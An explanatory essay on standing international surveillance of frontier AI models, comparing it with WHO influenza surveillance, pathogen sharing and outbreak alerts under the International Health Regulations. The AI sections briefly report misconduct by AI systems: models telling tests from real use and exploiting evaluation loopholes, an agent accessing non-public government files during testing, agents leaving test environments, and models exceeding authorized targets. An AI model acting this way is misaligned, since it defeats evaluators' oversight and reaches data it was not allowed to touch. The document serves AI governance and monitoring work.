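# Standing international surveillance of frontier AI models

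## What surveillance of AI models means

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models, and people in nearly every country use them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 700 million weekly users of the leading systems, with adoption above 50% of the population in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed in the meantime. Health authorities face much the same dilemma when a new disease appears, and surveillance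 is one of their main tools for dealing with it.

The World Health Organization's treaty on reporting outbreaks, the *International Health Regulations (2005)*, defines surveillance as "the systematic ongoing collection, collation and analysis of data" for public health purposes, together with the timely passing of results to people who can assess them and respond. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* (Baker and Fidler, 2006) quotes an older definition, under which officials collect data in order to plan, carry out and evaluate public health work. Under either definition, an office that only collects and stores data is not conducting surveillance. Applied to AI, surveillance means the continuous, systematic collection and analysis of data about frontier models and their effects, and the delivery of the findings to those who must act on them.

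### Evaluation, inspection and the watching of people

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. It yields one result for one model under one set of conditions. Surveillance needs many such tests, repeated in the same way on each new model so that a change shows up as a change. Most of what AI governance has so far is evaluations. (The vocabulary is a small trap here. In WHO's *Early detection, assessment and response to acute public health events* (2014), a guide for national health authorities, "evaluation" means the periodic review of the surveillance system itself.)

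Inspectors who check treaty compliance, such as arms inspectors, visit a site to find out whether a state has kept its word, and the state has every reason to hide a breach. Surveillance is meant to establish what is happening, regardless of who is at fault. The health treaty does use the terms "inspection" and "verification", but in more limited senses. Officials inspect baggage, containers or facilities for a health risk, and a government verifies an event by confirming to WHO what is happening in its territory. Surveillance can never be fully separated from compliance checking, because once a law requires developers to report incidents, a report used for surveillance also shows whether the developer obeyed. Developers who expect punishment for what they report will presumably report less.

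Surveillance of AI models, in this sense, monitors the models rather than people. It needs test scores, counts and accounts of incidents, but usually not anyone's name. The treaty has a separate term, "public health observation", for monitoring one traveller's health over time. Some AI companies monitor their customers in a comparable way. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes two such schemes, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing, in which the company verifies who its users are, monitors them and can revoke their access to advanced capabilities.

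### Indicators and events

Health authorities collect information through two channels. Indicator-based surveillance regularly collects the same defined measurements from the same sources. Event-based surveillance picks up and checks reports of unusual events from any source, official or not. In an example from WHO's guide, a health worker goes through the clinic's records and formally reports a rise in suspected cholera deaths that meet the national case definition, which is indicator-based surveillance. If a community leader mentions that several adults in his village have died of acute watery diarrhoea, that is a report for event-based surveillance.

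The two channels have different weaknesses. According to *Event-based Surveillance*, a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, indicator reports are usually credible because clinicians report only cases that fit the definition, but they come after the patient has sought care. Event reports can arrive before anyone has seen a doctor, but someone has to check them. For AI, an institute that ran the same hacking test on every new frontier model would be collecting an indicator. A company that publicly reported finding an AI agent (a model acting on its own through software tools) inside its servers would be supplying an event report.

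WHO classifies event information by how thoroughly it has been checked. Information that suggests an acute risk is a signal. A signal becomes an event once someone verifies it, and an alert once someone also assesses the risk and finds that it calls for action. The channels can also merge over time. A health ministry might first hear of heat waves through ad hoc reports, and later set temperature thresholds and collect readings every day. Reports of AI agents leaving their test environments, which reached the public one by one in 2026, could also be collected routinely if someone defined what to count.

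### The chain from case to alarm

A working surveillance system, for a virus or for a model, has to settle six matters in order.

1. *What counts as a case.* For cholera this is the case definition. For AI the candidates include a model that reaches a capability threshold (a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which stated measures are to follow) and a serious incident (an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes grave harm, as some law or agreement defines it). Two countries that draw the line in different places cannot add up their counts.

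2. *How a sample is obtained.* A nurse takes a swab, and the virus has no owner who can refuse. A frontier model normally sits on its developer's computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, since its developer has published the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. For the rest, a tester either uses the public product after release or relies on pre-deployment access, meaning permission to test before release. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors whom the companies select. "Entirely" goes too far, because public institutes test some models before release. But access for those institutes has mostly depended on the developer's consent too.

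3. *Who tests it.* Disease networks have reference laboratories, whose methods and results the other laboratories use as their standard. AI has developers, firms that developers hire, private evaluators and a few public institutes, with no agreed reference among them. Skill alone does not solve the problem. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so that a competent tester can still miss a dangerous capability.

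4. *How results are pooled.* Laboratories can combine their results only if they ran the same test under the same conditions and recorded what those conditions were. For AI this is harder than it sounds, for reasons that take up the next few paragraphs.

5. *Who decides, and when.* Somebody has to read the pooled results on a known date and choose. The global influenza network does this twice a year. Frontier models change within weeks, which bears on how long the gap between decisions can be.

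6. *How an alarm is raised between decisions.* A dangerous finding the day after a meeting cannot wait for the next one. The system needs contacts who answer at any hour, and a rule about which findings go to them.

A failure at an early step of surveillance weakens every later step. A fast alert is of little use if nobody could get access to the model, and a scheduled meeting cannot base a decision on results that are not comparable.

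### What can change under one product name

An AI product's name is much less precise than the name of a virus strain, because it may cover many model versions, each a fixed state of the weights. Five things can change while the name stays the same, and each affects an older test result differently.

New weights from a new training run make a new model. No earlier result carries over, and testing starts again from nothing.

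Further training, or post-training, refines an existing model. Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from this stage and from using more computing power when the model runs, although larger initial training runs still help. Because further training changes the weights, the earlier result no longer measures the current model, though it remains a reasonable first guess. Anyone with the weights of an open-weight model can train it further, and Biometric Update notes that nobody can recall weights once they have left the provider's control. A test of the published model therefore does not measure the versions that others may train from it.

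Safeguards are the filters, refusals and access rules that stand between the model's abilities and its users. If only the safeguards change, earlier tests of raw ability with the safeguards off still hold, but tests of what an ordinary user can get out of the product do not. Published figures do not always separate the two kinds of test. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares two models on a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, "without production safeguards", did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. Because the 48% was measured with Sol's safeguards removed, it cannot stand for the product that customers used. The sentence reporting these results also leaves unclear whether Astra's own safeguards were on.

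The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. An older test result holds for the harness used in that test, and nobody knows how well it applies to another harness until someone reruns the test. The clearest demonstration comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player gets no instructions and must work out the goal by trial and error. People can solve all the games. In September 2026, the foundation behind the benchmark published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

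Both numbers are correct. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the lower score comes from its Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so that earlier work stays usable. ARC Prize uses the first harness to compare models under one minimal interface, and the second to measure how well a model performs with the context features its provider designed for it. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect from retained reasoning and compaction for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no change to the model.

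Computing time per answer is the last of the five. Many models now have a setting for how much intermediate reasoning they generate before they reply, and ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of it in each harness:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
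| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the Standard harness, the score more than triples between low and maximum effort, while in the other harness it hardly changes. A result at one setting is also not a floor for higher settings, since Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. An earlier result therefore holds only for its own setting, and the size of the error from ignoring the setting depends on the harness.

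Careless pooling of such numbers is already a problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how a comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol spread widely, including through the outlet's own launch coverage, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness and Astra's from the adapter. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a large jump, but a committee comparing the wrong pair would have overestimated it. A second laboratory can use a result only if it comes with the exact model version, the state of the safeguards, the harness and the reasoning setting. The common harness is better for tracking a trend, but the higher score matters more for judging danger, since a capable attacker will not choose the weaker harness.

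### Why one country's watch is not enough

Few governments can do any of this. The main group of public testers is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by the British member, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The health regulations bind 196 countries, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations* page. Even counting every EU state as a member, about 160 of those countries are outside the Network. Some of them, China above all, can test models by themselves. Most of them probably cannot seriously test a frontier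 model, and certainly not before its release.

A country with its own institute can still lose early access to new models through another government's decision. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that for a time in 2026 the US administration blocked American laboratories from giving UK AISI early access to their models, and lifted the block only on 11 October. Models can also affect other countries before they are on sale. Australia's prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on the country's Medicare statistics portal, and Biometric Update reports that this happened during testing, before the system had reached any customer. Monitoring products on the Australian market would not have caught it.

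Parts of an international system for surveillance of AI models exist. The Network completed its first guidance on good testing practice in July 2026. The United Nations has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which plans to publish annual reports and shorter briefs on fast-moving issues, according to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*. On 16 July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a World AI Cooperation Organisation that China promotes, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

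Other pieces of international surveillance are still requests or promises. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). They also called for shared incident reporting, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). In October, about 400 scientists asked for a registry of serious security incidents. The Paris call, a French-led declaration, followed in November. It provides for "early warning systems" for serious incidents and a public repository of risk assessments in a standard format, which would make the assessments easier to pool, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* The declaration is not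 binding, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

As far as the public record shows, nobody had joined these pieces into a standing system by December 2026. No international body had all three of a common definition of a case, a right to obtain models for testing, and a fixed date by which it was required to make a decision about them. The UN General Assembly planned an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December to build support for a further dialogue in May 2027. The division of roles and the power to enforce were still unsettled.

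## The influenza network and its twice-yearly decision

For decades, governments have had a common definition of an influenza case and fixed dates for decisions, though never an unconditional right to samples. The virus changes constantly, so a vaccine that worked one winter may protect poorly the next. Every February and September, a small group of laboratory scientists meets at WHO's invitation to recommend which viruses manufacturers should use for the next vaccine, in February for the northern hemisphere's winter and in September for the southern hemisphere's. Their evidence comes from the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System (GISRS), a network of laboratories that has operated since 1952. Insider.gr's *Νέες συστάσεις ΠΟΥ για την σύνθεση του εμβολίου γρίπης*, a Greek account of a WHO release, reports that GISRS is the oldest worldwide platform for disease surveillance and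 that seasonal influenza kills about 290,000 to 650,000 people a year.

In 2021 WHO counted more than 150 laboratories, in 126 countries, areas and territories, that contributed to the network and could share viruses. Most are national influenza centres. Above them, WHO currently lists seven collaborating centres, which are the network's reference laboratories, and four essential regulatory laboratories, which help turn a recommendation into a vaccine that regulators can approve.

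### From a swab to a vaccine

One of the viruses in the current recommendation is A/Darwin/1454/2025, an influenza A virus. Like every vaccine virus, it came from a patient's swab, in this case one taken in Darwin, in northern Australia, in 2025. The 1454 is a laboratory number. The virus's subtype, H3N2, refers to the two proteins on its surface, haemagglutinin and neuraminidase.

Clinics that take part in surveillance swab some of their patients with fever and cough and send the swabs to a national influenza centre. WHO's *National influenza centres* explains that the country's health ministry designates the centre and WHO formally recognises it. Staff at the centre identify the type and subtype of each patient's virus, and the weekly counts go into a shared WHO database. This is routine indicator-based surveillance, but the laboratories can also switch to other work quickly. In January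 2020, according to WHO, Nepal's centre became the country's first reference laboratory for testing for the new coronavirus.

The national centre then ships a selection of its viruses, including any that look unusual, to a collaborating centre. Five collaborating centres, in Atlanta, Beijing, London, Melbourne and Tokyo, work mainly on human influenza, and two, in Memphis and in Koltsovo in Siberia, specialise in animal viruses and how they spread to people. Their scientists grow the virus, sequence its genes and test how well existing antibodies work against it. The quality of the overall picture depends on which national centres send viruses. WHO divides the world into 17 influenza transmission zones, and in 2019 only eight sent enough specimens before the vaccine meeting for the collaborating centres to identify new variants reliably.

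A virus that the meeting chooses must be adapted before manufacturers can use it. They still grow much of the world's influenza vaccine in hens' eggs, where viruses from patients often grow badly. Specialised laboratories therefore combine the surface proteins of the chosen virus with the internal genes of a strain that grows well. Manufacturers receive this combined virus, called a candidate vaccine virus, and the reagents they need to measure each dose. To save time, laboratories often prepare candidates before the meeting for several viruses that it might choose.

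WHO can only recommend a vaccine composition, and national or regional authorities approve the one used in each country. EMA's *EU recommendations for the seasonal influenza vaccine composition for the season 2026/2027* records that the European Union's experts heard a presentation from the London collaborating centre in March 2026 and agreed to follow WHO's recommendation.

### Measuring how far a virus has changed

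Most of the argument at the meeting is about antigenic change, meaning change in the parts of the virus that antibodies attach to. The standard way to measure it is the haemagglutination-inhibition test. Haemagglutinin, the protein the virus uses to attach to human cells, also sticks to red blood cells. If a technician mixes enough virus with red cells in a small well, the virus links the cells into a loose mesh. Antibodies that block haemagglutinin prevent this, and the cells sink to the bottom in a compact dot.

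To measure how strong the antibodies are, the technician repeatedly dilutes the serum (the liquid part of blood, which carries them) by half, to one part in 20, 40, 80 and so on. The titre is the highest dilution at which the serum still prevents clumping. If serum against the vaccine virus has a titre of 1280 when tested with that virus and 160 when tested with a new one, the titre has fallen eightfold, or by three dilution steps (2 × 2 × 2). A difference of one step means little, because repeated runs of the same test often differ by that much. Laboratories commonly treat a fall of eightfold or more as a sign that the new virus is antigenically distinct.

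The serum usually comes from ferrets. A ferret that has never had influenza, and that researchers infect with a single virus, makes antibodies to that virus alone, so the comparison is clean. WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026), the report of the February meeting, contains such tests for subclade K, a variant of H3N2 that spread around the world in late 2025. Here are three of the sera, with their titres against three subclade K viruses:

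| Serum against | Vaccine that used this virus | Titre against its own virus | A/Tasmania/1035/2025 | A/Nepal/S3684/2025 | A/Sri Lanka/111/2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A/Croatia/10136RV/2023 | Northern, 2025–26 | 320 | below 40 | below 40 | 40 |
| A/Singapore/GP20238/2024 | Southern, 2026 | 2560 | 320 | 320 | 640 |
| A/Darwin/1454/2025 | Northern, 2026–27 | 640 | 320 | 640 | 1280 |

Titres in the table are comparable only within a row, because sera differ in overall strength. A titre of 320 against the Tasmanian virus is an eightfold loss for the Singapore serum (2560 to 320) but a single twofold step for the Darwin serum. The Croatia serum represents the vaccine given in the northern hemisphere that winter, and its titre fell eightfold against the Sri Lankan virus and more than eightfold against the other two.

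An adult has been exposed to many influenza viruses and perhaps many vaccines, so their antibodies may cover a variant that ferret serum misses, or miss one that it covers. The laboratories therefore also tested 15 panels of serum from children, adults under 65 and older adults who had received the 2025–26 northern vaccine. For H3N2 they also used virus neutralisation, which measures whether serum stops the virus from infecting cells. In many of the panels, average titres against many recent H3N2 viruses were significantly lower than against the vaccine virus, which was consistent with the ferret results in February 2026.

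### How the meeting weighs the evidence

The February 2026 consultation lasted four days, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Updates Flu Vaccine in Response to Rapid Spread of New Variant*. Nine advisers from the collaborating centres and regulatory laboratories took part, including scientists from China, Russia and the United States. Others attend by invitation, and for the September meeting WHO (2026) lists staff of national influenza centres, specialists in animal influenza and experts in modelling.

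Four of the nine advisers declared that their research units had ties to industry, mostly research money from the vaccine maker Seqirus or from IFPMA, the pharmaceutical manufacturers' federation. WHO told all participants about these interests at the start, judged that they posed no conflict, and kept the four as advisers. Excluding everyone with such ties would deprive the meeting of much of its expertise, because few laboratories know how to isolate vaccine viruses and manufacturers pay those few for research on it.

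The advisers start by using the national centres' counts to see which viruses are circulating. Gene sequences arrive quickly and in large numbers, and they show how the viruses are related and which mutations are spreading. But nobody can reliably predict from a sequence how much a mutation will reduce protection, so the slower antigenic and serum tests still matter. A research collaboration also gives the meeting confidential estimates of how well the current vaccine is working.

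The vaccine has to match the following winter's viruses, so modelling groups forecast which variants will spread by estimating each one's fitness, roughly how fast it is gaining on its competitors. In the simplest version, if a variant grows from 5% to 10% of samples in a month, its ratio to all other variants slightly more than doubles, from 1:19 to 1:9. If the ratio kept growing at that rate, the variant would reach half of all samples in about three more months. Real variants seldom keep a constant rate, because people who catch them become immune. WHO publishes much of the evidence and its final choice, but no formula for deriving the choice from the evidence.

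The February 2026 decision on influenza B illustrates the judgement involved. Influenza B was rare worldwide at the time, and serum against the existing vaccine virus, B/Austria/1359417/2021, still reacted well with most B viruses. But a small group of variants, C.3 and its offshoot C.3.1, was increasing in East Asia and North America. The Austria serum had a titre of 320 against its own virus and only 20 or 40 against these variants. Serum against a C.3.1 virus, B/Pennsylvania/14/2025, was weaker against its own virus, with a titre of 80, but its titre was at least 40 against every virus in the published table, old or new. Replacing the Austria virus would therefore improve protection against the new variants if they spread, with little apparent loss if they did not, and the advisers replaced it.

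Every available C.3 or C.3.1 virus that laboratories had grown in eggs had mutated there, losing a site where a sugar molecule can attach to haemagglutinin. Serum against these egg-grown viruses reacted less well with the viruses in circulation. WHO still recommended one of them, B/Tokyo/EIS13-175/2025, for egg-based vaccines, and the Pennsylvania virus for the other kinds. People vaccinated under the same recommendation may therefore receive different influenza B components, one of which is known to be a poorer match.

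### Why the choice comes early, and what that costs

The meeting is in February because manufacturers need about six months to grow, purify, test and package hundreds of millions of doses, and northern vaccination campaigns start in September or October. By the peak of the next winter, the information behind the vaccine is at least ten months old, and a variant that appears in between can spread without a vaccine matched to it.

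In February 2014, WHO kept A/Texas/50/2012 as the H3N2 virus for the northern hemisphere vaccine. In late March, a few weeks after the decision, American laboratories first noticed H3N2 viruses that had drifted away from that strain. WHO changed the H3N2 component in September, but only in time for the southern hemisphere vaccine, and by winter the drifted viruses were dominant.

Researchers mostly use the test-negative design to estimate the damage from such a mismatch. They enrol patients who seek care for a respiratory illness, test everyone for influenza, and compare vaccination rates between those who test positive and those who test negative. If 40 of 100 positive patients and 50 of 100 negative patients had been vaccinated, the odds of vaccination are 40 to 60 and 50 to 50. The ratio of these odds is 0.67, and vaccine effectiveness is one minus that ratio, or 33%. Because everyone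 in the study sought care, the design removes much of the bias that arises when vaccinated people are quicker to see a doctor. The study is still observational, so researchers have to adjust for age, health and the time of year.

The US Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness Network used this design and found that the 2014–15 vaccine was 19% effective against influenza illness that led to an outpatient visit. For H3N2, the main virus that winter, it was 6% effective with a margin of error that included zero, so the study found no clear protection against such illness.

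The timing in 2025 was just as bad. WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2025) for the northern season of 2025–26 is dated 28 February, and Insider.gr puts the appearance of subclade K in August, when manufacturers were finishing their doses. The September meeting came a few weeks later. WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2025) for the 2026 southern season names the Singapore virus, a closer relative of subclade K but not a member of it. A subclade K virus entered the recommendation only in February 2026:

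| Meeting | Season | H3N2 virus for egg-based vaccines | Influenza B virus for egg-based vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Northern, 2025–26 | A/Croatia/10136RV/2023 | B/Austria/1359417/2021 |
| September 2025 | Southern, 2026 | A/Singapore/GP20238/2024 | B/Austria/1359417/2021 |
| February 2026 | Northern, 2026–27 | A/Darwin/1454/2025 | B/Tokyo/EIS13-175/2025 |
| September 2026 | Southern, 2027 | A/Darwin/1454/2025 | B/Tokyo/EIS13-175/2025 |

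Worldwide influenza detections peaked in December 2025, compared with February in the previous season, and were higher overall from September to January than a year before. Yet the vaccine worked better than the ferret tests would suggest. In November 2025, the UK Health Security Agency published early test-negative estimates from England, where subclade K already dominated. The vaccine was about 70 to 75% effective in preventing hospital attendance or admission among children and teenagers, and about 30 to 40% effective among adults, a typical figure for influenza vaccines.

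These numbers are not directly comparable with the 6% of 2014–15, so they don't show that the second mismatch was mild. The American study measured visits to outpatient clinics over a whole season, while the English one measured hospital care in the first weeks, when most people's vaccination was recent. Most vaccinated English children also receive a live vaccine as a nasal spray rather than the injection given to adults. Still, the English estimates suggest that a vaccine can be useful despite a poor ferret result. Gavi's *What happened to the feared ‘subclade K’ flu strain?* (July 2026) reports scientists' view that measuring human immunity alongside the existing methods could improve predictions of the risk from new strains. The advisers already consider human serum, but it comes from recently vaccinated people, so it is a limited guide to the immunity of a whole population.

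A later meeting would have better information. Vaccines made without eggs, particularly those based on nucleic acids such as mRNA, could in principle allow one because manufacturers can produce them faster. For now, WHO recommends viruses for these vaccines on the same day as for egg-based ones.

### What countries receive for their samples

The network depends on countries sending viruses abroad, and in early 2007 Indonesia stopped. It was then among the countries worst hit by H5N1, a bird influenza that killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Its government had learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian virus sent to the WHO network. Indonesia could expect to receive little of any such vaccine, because rich countries had already reserved most of the world's production capacity. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, withheld further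 samples until the terms changed. Critics replied that she was endangering everyone, including Indonesians, because nobody could track the virus or prepare a vaccine without samples. Both sides had a point, and the dispute took four years to settle.

The settlement was the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework, which WHO's member states adopted unanimously in 2011. *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos* describes its purpose as the timely sharing of viruses and, "on an equal footing", the fair sharing of vaccines and other benefits. The Framework uses money and contracts to do this.

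Companies that make influenza vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests and use GISRS pay WHO a yearly contribution. WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* set these contributions at half of the network's running costs, or about 28 million dollars a year at first. By 2021 WHO had collected more than 225 million dollars. Most of it pays for laboratories and preparedness in countries where these are weak, and a smaller part is set aside for the next pandemic. Huvos counts 86 countries that have received support.

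The contracts are standard agreements that accompany the virus. One covers transfers between laboratories in the network and discourages them from patenting the material. The other binds outside recipients, mainly companies. A vaccine or drug maker must accept at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least a tenth of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it produces it, or reserving at least a tenth for WHO at an affordable price. Companies sign before a pandemic to get the virus, but they have to deliver during one, when every government wants the vaccine. Nobody knows whether companies, or the governments of the countries where their factories are, would honour these promises, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2011.

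The Framework has two large gaps. It covers only influenza viruses with the potential to cause a human pandemic, so a seasonal virus such as A/Darwin/1454/2025 moves through the network without any such contract. It was also written for physical samples, so a company that can build a vaccine from a published gene sequence may never need the virus, and would then not have to sign a contract.

Control over sequence data is also a problem. The vaccine meeting relies on GISAID, a database outside WHO that became popular because it promised to treat the scientists who submit data fairly. According to an opinion article in Think Global Health, GISAID stopped regular updates of its COVID-19 data to several analysis services in October 2025, including Nextstrain, the most widely used tool for tracking how viruses evolve. The article concludes that a multilateral system cannot depend on a private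 body that can cut off access on its own, and recommends that WHO run its own database. It also acknowledges that the government-run alternatives have weaknesses, since a government can cut funding or block access in a political dispute.

Governments have been trying to extend the bargain to other diseases. They adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but postponed its most disputed part, an annex on access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits. The annex would guarantee access to vaccines and other products to countries that share samples and sequences from an outbreak. Its proposed laboratory network is modeled on GISRS. In February 2026, according to WHO's *Six Years After Covid-19's Global Alarm*, member states were still negotiating the annex ahead of that year's World Health Assembly. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, so every dissatisfied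 government has some power to delay the whole treaty.

### The 2026 meetings after the US withdrawal

President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO on 20 January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, about a month before the February vaccine meeting. The Atlanta collaborating centre, which is run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and is one of the meeting's main laboratories, still took part. WHO's report lists Rebecca Kondor of the Atlanta centre and Richard Webby of the Memphis centre among the nine advisers, and it still names the CDC as one source of reference viruses for laboratories. A WHO list from June 2026 also includes both American centres.

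Four agencies supply manufacturers with candidate viruses and reagents. The Australian, British and Japanese agencies each had an adviser at the February meeting, but the American one, part of the Food and Drug Administration, did not. WHO's report gives no reason for this, and the withdrawal is only one possible explanation.

The larger risk lies in the clinics and national centres of poorer countries. The CDC has long paid for influenza surveillance abroad, and the countries it funded supplied about 71% of the specimens that went into the vaccine consultations. If that money ended suddenly, the advisers could have far fewer specimens to review. The network has coped with gradual cuts before, when the CDC reduced its funding per country by about 75% over ten years and the number of specimens tested each year stayed stable. Whether it could cope with an abrupt cut is much less certain, especially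 in the zones that already sent too few specimens.

The September 2026 meeting issued its recommendation on schedule, on the 25th. CIDRAP's *WHO selects viruses for 2027 southern hemisphere flu shots* reports that the experts reviewed influenza activity from February to August and chose the same viruses as in February, for both egg-based and other vaccines. As at each meeting, they also reviewed viruses in animals so that laboratories can prepare candidate vaccine viruses against a possible pandemic. An urgent warning about such a virus would go through the health treaty's separate alert system. The southern season typically starts in April, so people there will have a vaccine containing a subclade K virus about twenty months after the variant appeared.

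## The International Health Regulations and outbreak alerts

Urgent warnings about dangerous new viruses go through the International Health Regulations, a treaty that for a long time covered very little. The first version, from 1969, applied to six diseases, and WHO notes that by 1981 only cholera, plague and yellow fever were left. When SARS, a new and often fatal pneumonia, broke out in southern China in late 2002, the treaty did not oblige China to tell anyone. The current Regulations, in force since June 2007, apply to any event that might become an international emergency, whatever its cause.

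### From a local report to WHO

Every government must designate a National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. Under the treaty text in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), national officials must be capable of assessing any urgent report within 48 hours. If they conclude the event may be a "public health emergency of international concern", the focal point must notify WHO within 24 hours. Such an emergency is an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. WHO should therefore hear of a serious outbreak within three days of the report reaching the national level.

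The 24 hours a country has to notify WHO start only when it finishes assessing the outbreak, so a government that is still assessing can argue that it is not yet late. The 48-hour figure for assessment comes from an annex on the capacities each country must build, and the article on notification sets no time limit for assessment. India, Malaysia, New Zealand, Russia and the United States proposed adding a 48-hour limit to that article (WHO, 2023), but the adopted text does not include one.

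Officials make the assessment with a test in Annex 2 of the treaty. They must notify even a single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza. For anything else they answer four questions:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international restrictions on travel or trade?

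If the answer to any two of the four questions is yes, the government must notify WHO. Officials must always apply these questions to certain diseases, including cholera and Ebola, and to any other event of potential international concern, even if its cause is unknown. The threshold is deliberately low, since the government reports only that an event *may* be an emergency. The fourth question is strange because it makes a government more likely to have to report an outbreak when other countries are likely to overreact to it. One of its prompts is whether foreign officials or international media have asked for information.

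### A worked example: Ebola in 2026

On 15 May 2026, according to WHO (2026), the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) announced that laboratory tests had found Bundibugyo virus, a rare cause of Ebola disease, in eight samples. Uganda confirmed an imported case the same day. ECDC's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) gives the case counts at that point, and allAfrica's *What Is the Bundibugyo Virus Disease?* (2026) describes the virus and the area. Annex 2 then works out as follows:

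| Question | Evidence in mid-May 2026 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths; no approved vaccine or specific treatment | Yes |
| Unusual or unexpected? | Other Ebola outbreaks are common in the DRC, but this virus last appeared there in 2012 | Probably yes |
| International spread? | Two confirmed cases in people who had travelled from the DRC; likely origin in a busy mining area of a border province | Yes |
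| Travel or trade restrictions? | Earlier Ebola epidemics led many governments to restrict travel | Yes |

The test requires only two yes answers, and the outbreak clearly met it by mid-May. A more instructive question is when it could first have done so. WHO officials believe the virus had been circulating for "a couple of months", as Kresge, Kinzelmann and Kew report in *Ebola outbreak likely started months ago, spread undetected in Africa*. The first confirmed death was on 20 April, and an event on 5 May, possibly a funeral, infected many people at once. Local authorities had used tests for a different Ebola strain, which came back negative, and the symptoms resemble those of malaria.

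Annex 2 does not require a laboratory result. A cluster of unexplained deaths can count as serious, and the annex lists an unknown agent as an example of an unusual event. So officials who had recognised such a cluster in late April would already have answered yes to two of the annex's questions. But officials can only assess an event that somebody has noticed, and the long delay in 2026 came before anyone noticed.

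### Unofficial reports and verification

WHO may use reports from any source, such as a newspaper, a doctor or another country, without waiting for the government concerned to come forward. It must then ask that government to verify the report, and the government has 24 hours to reply with whatever information it has. Countries must also, as far as practicable, tell WHO within 24 hours about risks abroad that they discover through imported or exported cases. Uganda's imported case would have pointed to an outbreak in the DRC even if the DRC had reported nothing.

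WHO must offer to help assess a potential emergency, but it has no right to enter a country. If the government declines, WHO should share what it knows with other states when the risk is large enough. Otherwise, WHO generally keeps a government's reports about its own outbreak confidential until there is a reason to release them, such as a declared emergency or confirmed international spread. Governments are more willing to report early if the news does not immediately reach every trading partner, but those partners lose some time to respond.

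### Declaring an emergency

The WHO Director-General decides whether an event is an international emergency, after consulting the affected government. If the two agree that it is one, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee what countries should do. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether the event is an emergency. The Director-General picks the committee's members from a standing roster of experts, and they should include at least one nominated by the affected state. That state may argue its case before the committee but cannot ask for a postponement. The resulting recommendations are not binding and expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them.

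In May 2026 the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared the Ebola emergency two days after laboratory confirmation and before the committee had met. In WHO (2026), he points out that no Director-General had done this before. The committee's temporary recommendations followed on 22 May. In the West African epidemic, WHO announced the outbreak in March 2014 but did not declare an emergency until August.

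The faster declaration did not contain the outbreak. By 6 October the DRC had recorded 8,728 confirmed cases and 4,205 confirmed deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The virus had already been spreading for a long time, no vaccine existed for it, and insecurity and displacement hampered the response. An earlier alert would probably have helped, but nobody knows by how much.

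### What the 2024 amendments changed

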